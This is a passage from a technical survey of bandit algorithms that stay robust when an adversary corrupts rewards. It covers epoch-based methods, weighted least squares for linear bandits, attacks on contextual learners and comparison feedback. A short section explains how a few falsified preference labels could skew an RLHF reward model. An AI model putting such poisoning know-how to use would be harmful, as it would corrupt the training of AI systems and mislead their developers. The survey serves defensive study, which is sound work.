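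Under a refined bound, corrupting an unrelated arm does little harm, because the C in arm a's term is the larger of the total changes to arm a and the total changes to the best arm.

The main weakness is that the formula divides C by the gap. Gupta and colleagues point out that in the standard hard case, where every gap is $\sqrt{K/T}$, the regret can be of order $K^{1.5}C\sqrt T$. Even a constant amount of corruption then spoils the guarantee.

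### Keeping every arm in play

Gupta and colleagues avoid this multiplication with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never eliminates an arm. It works in epochs, each at least about four times as long as a typical earlier one, and repeats these steps:

1. It estimates each arm's gap using only the previous epoch's rewards. In epoch m it treats any estimate below $2^{-m}$ as $2^{-m}$.
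2. It plans to pull each arm a number of times proportional to one over the square of its estimated gap.
3. It mixes these pulls at random through the next epoch.

Forgetting old epochs limits how long false rewards can do harm, and continuing to sample every arm gives the learner new evidence about the ones it has underrated. The random order increases the amount of corruption needed to mislead the learner. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and B will receive about 400 of them. To raise B's average by 0.1, a weak adversary, which doesn't know which rounds will go to B, has to add 0.1 to B's score in all 10,000 rounds, using a budget of 1,000. If it knew which rounds would go to B, it would need only about 40.

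The damage is then roughly proportional to the budget. Hiding a gap of Δ for an entire epoch of N rounds takes corruption of order ΔN. If the next epoch is four times as long, the learner loses at most 4ΔN in it. In the proof, the influence of an epoch's corruption shrinks by a factor of 8 with each further epoch while the epochs grow by a factor of 4, so the later losses total at most a constant multiple of the first loss.

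With K arms the next epoch can be about K times longer still, which leads to regret of order

$$KC + \sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log^2(KT)}{\Delta_a}.$$

In the hard case, BARBAR tolerates a budget of $\sqrt{T/K}$ with almost no increase in regret.

The factor K is a real weakness of the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The adversary changes the good arm's reward to 0 for one entire epoch. All the arms then look equally good, so BARBAR schedules as many pulls for each bad arm as for the good one. The next epoch becomes K times longer than it should be, and the learner loses about (K − 1)C. Gupta and colleagues also found ways to remove the factor when the learner has extra information, such as C, the smallest gap or the best arm's mean reward, but they left the general case open.

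Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed it by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Their algorithm, BARBAT, makes every epoch long enough for the worst case and gives any spare rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. An adversary can no longer stretch an epoch, and spoiling a whole one costs about K times as much as before. The arm that looked best may be the wrong one, so BARBAT also demands more certainty in later, longer epochs. Its regret is of order

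$$C + \sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log T\log(KT)}{\Delta_a},$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. It doesn't need to know T either.

Ghaffari and colleagues had independently fixed the epoch lengths in 2024, but their bound, as Hu and Chen report it, uses the smallest gap for every arm, which can make it much larger. For example, if one of ten arms is 0.01 worse than the best and eight are 0.5 worse, the sum of 1/Δ is 116, while K divided by the smallest gap is 1,000.

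Tsallis-INF already achieved regret of order $C + \sum\log T/\Delta$ on true rewards, slightly better than BARBAT. Hu and Chen argue that BARBAT needs less computation, because Tsallis-INF has to solve a small optimisation problem in every round. BARBAT is also easier to share among several learners: if V learners cooperate on the same problem, each has about 1/V of the regret, and they need only order V log T communication. SAMBA, a policy-gradient method described in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, also avoids those optimisation problems and has a regret bound of order log T + C.

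The constants in these proofs are too large for a small site. With a failure probability of 1/T, BARBAR would split a million visitors evenly between the two restaurants, losing 50,000 points, and would start to favour A only after about 3.4 million visitors. With BARBAT's constants, this would happen after about 660,000. A practical version would explore far less than the proofs require.

### When the adversary sees the draw

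Layers and random epochs protect the learner by hiding its next choice from the adversary. But a strong adversary sees each pull before deciding what to change, so it doesn't use any of its budget on rounds where corruption would have no effect.

This makes corruption up to K times as harmful, even if the learner knows C. Suppose again that one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other K − 1 give 0. The attacker reports 0 whenever the learner pulls the good arm, until it has done so C times. Up to that point every arm has returned only zeros, so the learner can't tell which arm is good until it has pulled that arm more than C times. By then it will, on average, have pulled half of the other arms about C times each, so the regret is of order KC. A weak adversary would have to falsify the good arm's reward in every round, so its budget would last only C rounds.

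Wang and colleagues give this as a general lower bound, adapted from earlier work on linear bandits. Arm elimination with widened margins matches the bound because it doesn't rely on hiding the learner's choices from the adversary. A strong adversary's budget includes exactly the changes that enter the averages, so the C/n correction still covers them.

An unknown budget is a much harder problem. The steering argument from the earlier attacks shows that a learner with regret R on honest rewards can be forced into regret proportional to T by a budget of order R. Suppose someone claims an algorithm with regret of order $T^\alpha + C^\beta$ for every budget. Its regret on honest rewards is of order $T^\alpha$, so a budget of that size must be enough to cause regret of order T. The formula allows for this only if

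$$(T^\alpha)^\beta \ge T,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta \ge \frac1\alpha.$$

A learner with the usual $\sqrt T$ regret on uncorrupted rewards can't have a regret bound of the form $T^\alpha + C^\beta$ that is better than $\sqrt T + C^2$. A bound of the form $T^\alpha C^\beta$ must have $\beta \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, so the best such bound at $\alpha = 1/2$ is $C\sqrt T$.

Wang and colleagues designed algorithms that reach both. The first runs arm elimination in phases that double in length, and assumes a smaller corruption budget as it goes on, starting from at most $\sqrt{T/K}$. Once the assumed budget falls below the real one, the attacker may cause the algorithm to eliminate the best arm. By then, however, the algorithm collects so many rewards in each phase that an arm close to the best is sure to remain. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

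The second algorithm runs about log T copies of arm elimination, which assume budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Another bandit algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which one performs best. The regret is of order $KC\sqrt T$ or $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$, depending on which algorithm chooses among the copies. The second bound allows more regret on honest rewards. But if K is treated as a constant, it remains sublinear in T for budgets between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$, and it beats $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ once C exceeds about $T^{4/9}$.

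For the two restaurants and a budget of 500, KC is 1,000 and $KC^2$ is 500,000, which is five times the most the site could lose, so the site has a useful guarantee only if it knows the budget. Against a weak adversary, not knowing the budget makes almost no difference, because Tsallis-INF and BARBAT adapt to C without needing it as an input and still lose only order C to corruption.

Wang and colleagues also simulated ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45 over 200,000 rounds, using the attack by Jun and colleagues with budgets of up to 9,000. When the budget was known, widening the margins kept regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, while the earlier two-layer algorithm did badly. When it was unknown, the many-layered algorithm worked under little or no corruption, performed poorly at a budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000, where only the algorithms that choose among copies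 still worked.

Theory doesn't explain that last result, because KC is then 90,000, which is what a learner would lose by pulling the worst arm in every round. The bounds for unknown budgets are even larger. The experiments used a single attack that wasn't designed for these defences, so a better attack might do more damage.

### Giving up a small share of the reward

Zuo responds to the same impossibility by changing the goal. The learner has to collect a large share of the reward the best arm would have given, called the competitive ratio, rather than make its average regret per round shrink to zero. Zuo gives two algorithms whose ratio can be as close to 1 as the designer likes against a strong adversary, provided that C/T shrinks to zero as T grows.

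Both algorithms smooth the learner's choices, so that a small difference between two averages never fully determines which option it picks. The idea comes partly from the quantal response, a model from behavioural economics of people who usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. In its standard form, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. This is the same as adding a particular kind of random noise to each value and choosing the option with the highest result.

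A simple rule of this type picks each restaurant with probability proportional to exp(average/0.05). When the scores are honest, the site sends 88% of visitors to A and collects 98% of the best possible total. If a strong adversary reports 0 for every visit to A, the site still sends A about 45 visitors in every million. The adversary has to falsify those scores for as long as the site operates, so the budget it needs grows in proportion to T.

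The guarantee describes how the corruption an attacker needs grows with the number of visitors, so the amount itself can still be small. Over a million visitors, an attacker can succeed by falsifying 45 scores by a total of only 27, less than the 67 needed against UCB. Over a billion visitors, the attacker needs a total change of about 27,000 against this rule and about 100 against UCB. Sending a fixed 2% of visitors to a restaurant chosen at random does better in this example. The site would collect 99.8% of the best total when scores are honest, and an attacker would have to falsify about 10,000 visits to A over a million visitors.

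### Training a learner against attackers

All of these defences were designed by hand. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) instead trains a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to withstand false rewards. After training on many decision problems, the network chooses each action in a new problem based on the record of past actions and rewards, without any change to its weights.

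During training, a population of simulated adversaries alters the rewards to make the network perform as badly as possible, while the network learns to use the altered record to pick the best action. In the paper's tests, the trained network outperformed existing methods, including some built for contaminated rewards, at various levels of poisoning. Such tests cover only the attacks tried, whereas the bounds for the hand-designed algorithms hold for every adversary with a given budget, including one that knows the algorithm.

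### The guarantees compared

The table leaves out constants, and its last two rows also leave out logarithmic factors. All sums run over the inferior arms. The third column shows which changes count toward the budget C.

| Method | Adversary | Changes counted | C known? | Rewards used for regret | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened margins | Strong | Chosen arm | Yes | True | $KC+\sum\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}$ |
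| Many layers | Weak | Largest per round | No | Corrupted | $\sum\frac{KC+\log T}{\Delta_a}\log(KT)$ |
| BARBAR | Weak | Largest per round | No | True | $KC+\sum\frac{\log^2(KT)}{\Delta_a}$ |
| BARBAT | Weak | Largest per round | No | True | $C+\sum\frac{\log T\log(KT)}{\Delta_a}$ |
| Tsallis-INF | Weak | Largest per round | No | Corrupted | $\sum\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}+\sqrt{C\sum\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}}$ |
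| Shrinking assumed budget | Strong | Chosen arm | No | True | $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$ |
| Choosing among copies | Strong | Chosen arm | No | True | $KC\sqrt T$ or $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ |

The table leaves out Zuo's algorithms because their guarantees are competitive ratios, which aren't a form of regret. BARBAT's row omits the term that doesn't depend on T.

### Linear lower bounds and square-root upper bounds

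Tsallis-INF's regret grows only with the square root of C, so it appears to beat every other method in the table and to contradict two proofs that regret must grow in proportion to C.

One of those proofs uses the swapping example from the beginning, in which an adversary makes two arms indistinguishable for 2C rounds. Gupta and colleagues conclude from it that an adversary can make any learner lose order C, even one that knows C. This loss is measured in true rewards, while the square-root bound is for loss measured in corrupted rewards.

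The two kinds of regret can differ by up to 2C, because corruption can shift the best arm's total and the learner's by C each. In the swapping example, the difference reaches 2C if the learner pulls the worthless arm in all 2C rounds. Adding 2C to the bound for Tsallis-INF gives its regret on true rewards. The square root of a product is at most the average of the two factors, so for one inferior arm

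$$\sqrt{C\,\frac{\log T}{\Delta}} \le \frac12\left(C + \frac{\log T}{\Delta}\right),$$

and the total is of order $C + \log T/\Delta$. For the two restaurants and a budget of 5,000, the formula gives about 970 on corrupted rewards, leaving out constants, and up to 10,970 on true ones. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* makes the same point in a footnote, warning that the square-root bound uses a different definition of regret from most work on corruption. Wang and colleagues remark that this bound can be better than BARBAR's. On true rewards that is still correct, but the advantage comes from the missing factors of K and log T.

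The other proof, by Lykouris and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with the Tsallis-INF bound because both count corrupted rewards when measuring regret. The proof applies to any learner whose regret on honest rewards is of order log T. For any two exponents ε < ε′ between 0 and 1, there is a problem with a corruption budget C between $T^{\varepsilon}$ and $T^{\varepsilon'}$ on which the learner has regret of order C with at least a constant probability.

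The argument compares two towns. In the first, A's true average is 0.4 and B's is 0.5, so the learner visits A only about log T times in all. The rounds between $T^{\varepsilon}$ and $T^{\varepsilon'}$ can be divided into order log T stretches, each running from some round N to round 3N, so at least one stretch contains only a constant number of visits to A on average.

In the second town, A really averages 0.6, but an adversary subtracts 0.2 from its scores until round N, when that quiet stretch begins. Until then, the two towns look the same. During the stretch, the learner visits A so rarely that, with constant probability, it doesn't discover the improvement. In that case it loses 0.1 in almost all of those 2N rounds, or about 0.2N in total. It gained about 0.1N in the first N rounds by choosing B over the corrupted A, so its regret on corrupted rewards is about 0.1N, half of the adversary's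 budget of 0.2N.

Tsallis-INF avoids this limit because its bound covers only average regret. In some runs, the learner detects soon after round N that A has become the better choice, so it keeps most of the early gain and finishes with regret of about −0.1N. These runs can offset the bad ones in the average without making the bad ones any rarer. Lykouris and colleagues show that if negative regret counts as zero, the average must be nearly proportional to C on some problems, even for learners whose regret on uncorrupted rewards is almost as high as $\log^2 T$.

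## When actions share parameters: linear, contextual and preference feedback

The algorithms described so far learn about each arm separately, so a fake score for restaurant A changes only the site's estimate for A. A site with 100,000 restaurants can't try them all. It can instead describe each restaurant by d features, such as price, distance and type of cooking, and assume that the mean score is a weighted sum of the features:

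$$\text{mean reward of } x = x\cdot\theta = \sum_{j=1}^d x_j\theta_j.$$

Here x is the restaurant's list of features and θ is a list of unknown weights, the same for every restaurant. This problem is called a linear bandit. In a linear contextual bandit, the feature lists change from round to round because they also describe the current visitor.

The learner has only d numbers to estimate, so it can achieve regret of order $d\sqrt T$ however many actions there are. But every reward it observes, corrupted or not, affects its predictions for all the actions.

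### A worked example with two features

Suppose the two features are the shares of meat and vegetarian dishes on the menu. A grill has features (1, 0), a bistro (0.8, 0.2) and a vegetarian café (0, 1). The true weights are 0.5 and 0.6, so the café has the highest mean score. The site has sent 1,000 visitors to the grill, 20 to the bistro and none to the café. For simplicity, assume every honest score equals its restaurant's mean.

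Least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors. With two weights and two restaurants visited, it can match both averages exactly. If the grill averages g and the bistro averages b, then $\theta_1 = g$ and $0.8\theta_1 + 0.2\theta_2 = b$, which gives

$$\theta_2 = 5b - 4g.$$

An attacker now changes a single score to 0. These are the site's predictions:

| | Grill | Bistro | Café |
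|---|---|---|---|
| All scores honest | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.600 |
| One grill score changed to 0 | 0.4995 | 0.520 | 0.602 |
| One bistro score changed to 0 | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0.470 |

The fake score at the grill has almost no effect. The fake score at the bistro lowers the bistro's average by 0.026 and the café's prediction by five times as much, even though nobody has been to the café. The grill now looks best, and a learner that always follows its highest prediction would keep choosing it.

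In general, changing the reward of action $x'$ by c moves the prediction for action x by

$$c\,x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x', \qquad \Sigma = \sum_s x_s x_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all past observations. The size of this shift is at most $|c|\,u(x)\,u(x')$, where $u(x) = \sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}$ measures how uncertain the learner is about x. In the example u is 0.03 for the grill, 0.22 for the bistro and 1.13 for the café. A false reward therefore does most damage when both the action it belongs to and the action being predicted lie in directions the learner has seldom explored.

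LinUCB, the linear version of UCB and a close relative of OFUL, adds a bonus proportional to u(x) to each prediction. It would still try the café after one fake score, because the café's bonus is 36 times the grill's. An attacker has to do only a little more to mislead it.

### Attacks on contextual learners

In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon and colleagues attack learners that choose news articles or adverts for visitors. Each article has its own weights, which the learner applies to the visitor's features, so a false click changes the predictions about one article for every kind of visitor.

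Their attacker picks one or more target articles and, whenever the learner shows any other article, replaces the reward with noise of mean 0. Uncorrupted rewards all have positive means, so a target now looks best for every visitor, and the steering argument from the attacks on separate arms applies to any learner with sublinear regret. According to the abstract, the total corruption is of order log T. The detailed bound for LinUCB is slightly weaker, with the number of non-target choices growing like $(\log T)^2$.

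This attack is hard to detect because the false rewards look like independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is the kind of feedback the learner is designed for. Garcelon and colleagues suggest that a site with earlier data on its articles could check for the attack by comparing the old averages with the new ones.

They also study an attacker who alters the visitor's features and leaves the reward alone. Suppose 60% of one type of visitor click on an article, and the attacker multiplies all the features by 3 whenever LinUCB is about to choose it. The learner records a click rate of 0.6 for features three times their true size, so its regression predicts only 0.2 for the same type of visitor with unaltered features. The multiplication doesn't change LinUCB's choice in that round, because it scales every article's prediction and bonus by the same factor. Every click in the data is genuine,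 as in the action-swapping attack on separate arms. The attacker needs to know the algorithm well enough to predict its choice, and needs a lower limit on the target's click rate.

In the hardest setting studied, the attacker can alter only one user's features, for instance through malware on that person's computer. Even then, the attacker can sometimes make LinUCB or a linear version of Thompson sampling show that user a target article most of the time.

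### Phased elimination

The café's prediction was fragile because the site had sent nearly everyone to the grill. Phased elimination avoids such lopsided data. It divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last. Within a phase, it spreads its pulls according to a G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest uncertainty among the surviving actions. It then fits θ using only that phase's data and drops actions whose predictions are clearly too low. A classical theorem guarantees that, after m pulls, the design gives $u(x)^2 \le d/m$ for every surviving action.

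For the three restaurants, the design splits the 1,020 visits evenly between the grill and the café and sends none to the bistro. A fake zero among the café's 510 visits lowers the café's prediction by about 0.001, compared with 0.13 before.

The theorem also limits the total damage. One false reward moves any prediction by at most $|c|\,u(x)\,u(x') \le |c|\,d/m$, so a corruption budget of C, which here counts only changes to the chosen action's reward, moves it by at most $dC/m$. The learner can add a term of that size to its margins, as arm elimination adds $C/n$. It may then spend the next phase, about 2m rounds, with an action that is worse by order $dC/m$, and lose order $dC$. Over all phases the loss is of order $dC \log T$.

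Bogunovic and colleagues introduced a corruption-robust algorithm for linear bandits in 2021. Di and Gu give its regret as order $\sqrt{dT\log K} + d^{3/2}C$, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner knows C. Liu and colleagues' algorithm reduces the second term to dC. No algorithm can improve the order of that term against a strong adversary, because Bogunovic and colleagues proved a lower bound of order dC that holds even for d unrelated arms.

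Phased elimination needs the same actions to be available throughout a phase. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that elimination doesn't work when the set of actions changes every round and may be infinite. For example, a website has to serve whoever arrives next, so it can't choose to test its options on 500 more visitors of the type it knows least about.

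### Giving uncertain observations less weight

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a remedy that works with changing actions. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, repeats three steps:

1. It fits θ by weighted least squares, with a small penalty that keeps θ from becoming too large.
2. It chooses the available action with the highest value of $x\cdot\hat\theta + \beta\,u(x)$, where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted θ.
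3. It gives the new observation the weight
$$w = \min\left\{1, \frac{\alpha}{u(x)}\right\}.$$

The learner gives less weight to observations that could move its estimate more. It computes each weight from its uncertainty about the action, without using the reward, so it doesn't have to identify which rewards are corrupted.

The threshold α is $R\sqrt d/C$, where R is the noise level. For scores between 0 and 1, R = 1/2 is large enough, so a budget of C = 10 and d = 2 features give α ≈ 0.07. A first score from the café would then have a weight of 0.06, if all the earlier scores had full weight. Falsifying that score by 1 would move the prediction for the café by 0.07, compared with 0.56 if the score had full weight.

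**The error in the estimate.** Taking R = 1 for simplicity, random noise contributes an error of order $\sqrt d\,u(x)$ to the prediction for x. Corruption contributes at most u(x) times

$$\sum_i w_i|c_i|\,u(x_i) \le \alpha\sum_i|c_i| = \alpha C = \sqrt d.$$

The weights thus limit the effect of the whole corruption budget to the size of the ordinary noise, and a bonus with β of order $\sqrt d$ covers both. An optimistic algorithm's regret in each round is at most $2\beta\,u(x)$, so we can bound the total regret by summing the uncertainties $u(x)$.

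A standard result bounds the sum of the uncertainties over rounds with full weight by order $\sqrt{dT}$, ignoring logarithms. Multiplying by β gives $d\sqrt T$, the usual regret without corruption.

In rounds with reduced weight, $w\,u(x) = \alpha$, so $u(x) = w\,u(x)^2/\alpha$. The sum of $w\,u(x)^2$ is at most of order $d \log T$. For example, with a single feature that always equals 1, $u^2$ is $1/n$ after $n$ observations, and $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows like $\log T$. With $d$ directions to explore, the total is about $d$ times as large. Leaving out the logarithm, the uncertainties add up to $d/\alpha = \sqrt d\,C$, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $dC$.

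The total regret is of order $d\sqrt T + dC$. Without the weights, the learner would have to widen β by about C in every round, and earlier algorithms of that kind had regret of order $d\sqrt T + dC\sqrt T$. With ten features, a million rounds and a corruption budget of 100, the weights reduce the corruption term from 1,000,000, which guarantees nothing, to 1,000.

CW-OFUL needs the budget C to set α. If C is unknown, using $\sqrt T$ in its place keeps regret at order $d\sqrt T$ for any budget up to $\sqrt T$ but gives no guarantee for larger budgets. He et al. prove that this limit is unavoidable. If a learner's worst-case regret on uncorrupted rewards is R, a budget of order R/d is enough to make its regret proportional to T on some problem. This is the same trade-off as for separate arms, except that the necessary budget is divided by d. If the adversary is weak, the learner can avoid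 the trade-off by combining CW-OFUL with COBE, which adapts to an unknown budget.

### Why the dimension enters as d or as its square root

For linear bandits, the two ways of measuring corruption lead to different powers of d. With C for changes to the chosen action and $C_\infty$ for the largest change in each round, Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T + \min\{dC, \sqrt d\,C_\infty\}.$$

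The reason is visible in a single phase of elimination. Suppose the learner draws actions from a design with average matrix $G = \sum_a p(a)\,aa^\top$. Falsifying the reward of a drawn action a by ε moves the prediction for action b by ε/m times the number

$$h(a) = b^\top G^{-1}a.$$

A strong adversary uses up its budget only in the rounds it corrupts, so it can wait for an action with a large h, which can be as high as d. A weak adversary uses up budget in every round it prepares to corrupt, whichever action the learner draws, so each unit of budget gains it only the average size of h. That average is at most the root mean square of h, which equals $\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}$ and is no more than $\sqrt d$.

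With d unrelated arms, h is d when the learner draws b and 0 otherwise. The strong adversary gets the full factor of d, while the weak one gets an average of 1. The factor of $\sqrt d$ appears when many actions overlap. For example, if actions are all the combinations of 100 yes-or-no features, h is the number of features on which a and b agree minus the number on which they differ. Its average size is about 8, close to $\sqrt{100}$. A weak adversary can get this full average by raising the rewards of actions that agree with b on most features and lowering the rewards of the rest.

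Only a learner that randomises can benefit from the lower rate. If the adversary can predict the next action, it can corrupt that action alone, and $C_\infty$ then equals C. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has regret of at least order $d\sqrt T + dC_\infty$ on some problem. Their phased elimination therefore draws a new action from the design in every round, whereas earlier versions specified only how many times to pull each action. CW-OFUL is deterministic, so it can't reach the $\sqrt d$ rate. It is an open question whether any algorithm can reach it when the actions change every round.

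### When the linear model is slightly wrong

Few real rewards are exactly linear in the features, and the deviation acts like corruption even without an adversary. If every prediction is off by a fixed ε, then C is εT and the bound dC grows in proportion to T.

Liu and colleagues show that the outcome is much better if the model is accurate for good actions and errs mainly on bad ones. Suppose the error for each action is at most ρ times its gap. The corruption the learner meets is then at most ρ times its own regret R, since regret is the sum of the gaps of the chosen actions. Substituting C = ρR into the usual bound gives, roughly,

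$$R \le d\sqrt T + d\rho R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \le \frac{d\sqrt T}{1-d\rho}.$$

If ρ is below about 1/(2d), the error at most doubles the regret. A specialised algorithm tolerates ρ up to order $1/\sqrt d$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for larger ρ.

### Strong corruption when the rewards also change

In an adversarial linear bandit, θ can change arbitrarily from round to round. A strong adversary may also falsify the observed reward. Changing θ cannot always reproduce this corruption, because the adversary can corrupt one action and spare a very similar one. Liu and colleagues gave the first bounds for this problem. Their regret bound against a strong adversary was of order $\sqrt{d^3T} + dC$, and they left open whether the first term could be $d\sqrt T$, as it is without corruption. Di and Gu have since shown that it can.

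As with EXP3, the obstacle is that inverse probabilities amplify rare observations. When the learner draws action j and observes y, the usual estimate for action i is $x_i^\top G^{-1}x_j\,y$. The factor multiplying y is at most $u(x_i)\,u(x_j)$, where u is defined with G in place of Σ. The term $u(x_j)$ can reach $1/\sqrt{p_j}$, where $p_j$ is the probability of drawing j.

Di and Gu give each action a radius $r_i \ge 1$ and replace the factor with

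$$k(i,j) = \frac{x_i^\top G^{-1}x_j}{r_j}, \qquad G = \sum_l \frac{p_l}{r_l}\,x_lx_l^\top.$$

The new weights inside G make up for the division by $r_j$, so the estimate is still right on average when nobody interferes. If the radii satisfy $x_l^\top G^{-1}x_l \le r_l^2$ for every action, then

$$|k(i,j)| \le \frac{r_i\,r_j}{r_j} = r_i.$$

Corrupting a reward can now shift the estimate for action $i$ by at most $r_i$ times the size of the change, no matter which action the learner drew. The radii never shrink, so the total shift over the game is at most $C$ times the final radius. A further adjustment to the estimate, which keeps the learner's own average reward accurate, raises the factor from $C$ to $3C$. The learner knows this limit, so it gives each action a bonus proportional to its radius, large enough to cancel the largest shift the adversary could have caused in the best action's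 estimate.

Large weights can still occur with these radii. For completely unrelated arms, the condition requires $r_i \ge 1/p_i$, and the estimate reduces to ordinary importance weighting. In that case the method resembles ExpRb, which records each arm's lowest probability and adds a matching bonus. The new part is choosing the radii jointly for actions with overlapping features. The algorithm derives them all from one $(d+1) \times (d+1)$ matrix, and the growth of that matrix limits the sum of the bonuses to order $dC \log(dT)$.

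With high probability, the regret for K actions is of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The learner must know C, and Di and Gu leave open what is achievable when it doesn't. For an infinite set of actions they lay a fine grid over the set, which gives $d\sqrt T + dC$. But with ten features and a million rounds the grid can have about $10^{63}$ points, so nobody could run the algorithm on it. Even for a short list of actions, each round requires solving a difficult optimisation problem for which they have no provably efficient method.

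The constants are also large. For ten features, 1,000 actions, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's bound on regret is about 1.9 million even without corruption, and the learner could lose at most 2 million. The result settles how regret grows with T, d and C, but it is not yet a practical defence. According to the paper's statement on AI use, the language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy, and the two authors audited the proofs.

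### Corruption together with heavy-tailed noise

The methods above assume that honest rewards rarely stray far from their means. Financial returns and some measures of user behaviour often do, and a genuine outlier then looks much like a false reward. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) requires only that the noise η have a finite average of $|\eta|^{1+\epsilon}$ for some ε between 0 and 1. The variance is finite when ε = 1 but may be infinite when ε is smaller.

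They replace the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, so one extreme reward can pull the estimate only so far. Before applying the loss, they divide each error by a scale that rises with the action's uncertainty and with C. When corruption determines the scale, this has the same effect as the weight $\alpha/u(x)$ in CW-OFUL. If the noise level is bounded, regret is of order

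$$d\,T^{\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}} + d\,T^{\frac{1-\epsilon}{2(1+\epsilon)}}\max\{1, C\}.$$

At ε = 1 this bound is again $d\sqrt T + dC$. At ε = 1/2 the factor multiplying dC is $T^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million rounds. The Huber threshold grows with time at the same rate. When the tails are heavier, the threshold has to be high enough to accept larger genuine outliers, so it also accepts larger false rewards.

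An earlier method by Yu and colleagues (2025) handled corruption and finite-variance noise, but it had to refit the model to all past data every round. Tani and Futami update the estimate using only the latest observation, so the work per round doesn't grow.

### Comparisons instead of scores

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give either a score. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and observes only which one wins. A common model gives action x a probability of

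$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-y)\cdot\theta}}$$

of beating action y. A comparison therefore carries information about the difference between two sets of features, and an attacker who reverses it corrupts the estimate in that direction.

False comparisons spread in the same way as false scores. Suppose diners preferred the grill to the bistro in 600 of 1,000 comparisons and the bistro to the café in 6 of 10, and nobody has compared the grill with the café. If the three restaurants' values are separate unknowns, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that the grill would beat the café with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time. Reversing two of the answers that favoured the bistro over the café changes the second odds to 4 to 6 and the prediction to 50%. Reversing two of the answers that favoured the grill over the bistro instead leaves the prediction at 69%.

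An attacker can do no more to a comparison than reverse it, so attacks that rely on a single enormous change are impossible. But the two reversed answers above were enough because people had rarely compared that pair. Uncertainty weighting addresses this weakness, and Di and Gu note that Di and colleagues extended it to dueling bandits in 2025.

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers is better, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model shares its parameters across all topics, so false labels on one topic can affect its ratings elsewhere. But the dC bounds don't apply to this setting, because it breaks several of their assumptions.

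The theory assumes the features are fixed in advance, but a neural network learns its features from the same labels that an attacker may have falsified. As a result, u(x) has no exact counterpart from which to calculate the weights. Treating the network's last layer as a fixed list of features would help only in principle, because with 4,000 features and 100 false labels, dC is 400,000, which is too large to be a useful limit for a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

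A bandit learner also chooses what to observe next, so it can return to a direction it is unsure about and collect honest feedback there. In offline training, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies, the labels are fixed beforehand, so the learner can't gather later evidence to outweigh the false ones. There may also be no single true θ to recover, because people disagree about which answers are good, and an honest minority view can look the same as corruption.

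Another difference is that regret adds up losses over the rounds of learning, while a developer cares about the quality of the finished model. Training pushes the model toward answers that the reward model rates highly. Some of the highest ratings may be errors in areas with few honest labels, where a small number of false labels have the most influence.

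## Learning in games when some players depart from the algorithm

In a game, a mistake by one player changes what the others learn from, even if nobody falsifies a figure.

Suppose a review site can check only one restaurant's new reviews each day, A's or B's, and a rival posts fakes about one of the two. The site scores 1 if it checks the restaurant with the fakes and −1 if it doesn't. The rival scores the opposite, so the game is zero-sum. A strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, and the only Nash equilibrium here is for both players to pick A with probability 1/2. If a bug makes the rival's software post about A every day for a month, the site learns to check A. Its scores are accurate, but they are a poor guide to what the rival will do once someone fixes the bug.

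### From regret to equilibrium

A player's regret in a game compares its total payoff with that of the best single action, taking the other player's moves as given. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the strategies of the site and the rival in round t, and let M be the table of the site's payoffs, so that the site expects $x_t^\top M y_t$. Then

$$R_x = \max_x \sum_t x^\top M y_t - \sum_t x_t^\top M y_t, \qquad R_y = \sum_t x_t^\top M y_t - \min_y \sum_t x_t^\top M y.$$

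Adding the two cancels the payoffs the players actually received. Dividing by T and writing $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average strategies gives

$$\frac{R_x + R_y}{T} = \max_x x^\top M\bar y - \min_y \bar x^\top M y.$$

The first term on the right is the most the site could earn against the rival's average strategy, and the second is the least the site could earn with its own average strategy. The payoff when both play their averages lies in between, so neither player can gain more than the difference by changing strategy alone. The average strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium up to an error of $(R_x+R_y)/T$, a result that Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, credit to Freund and Schapire. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the sum of the two regrets can't be either, and most of the proofs below depend on this.

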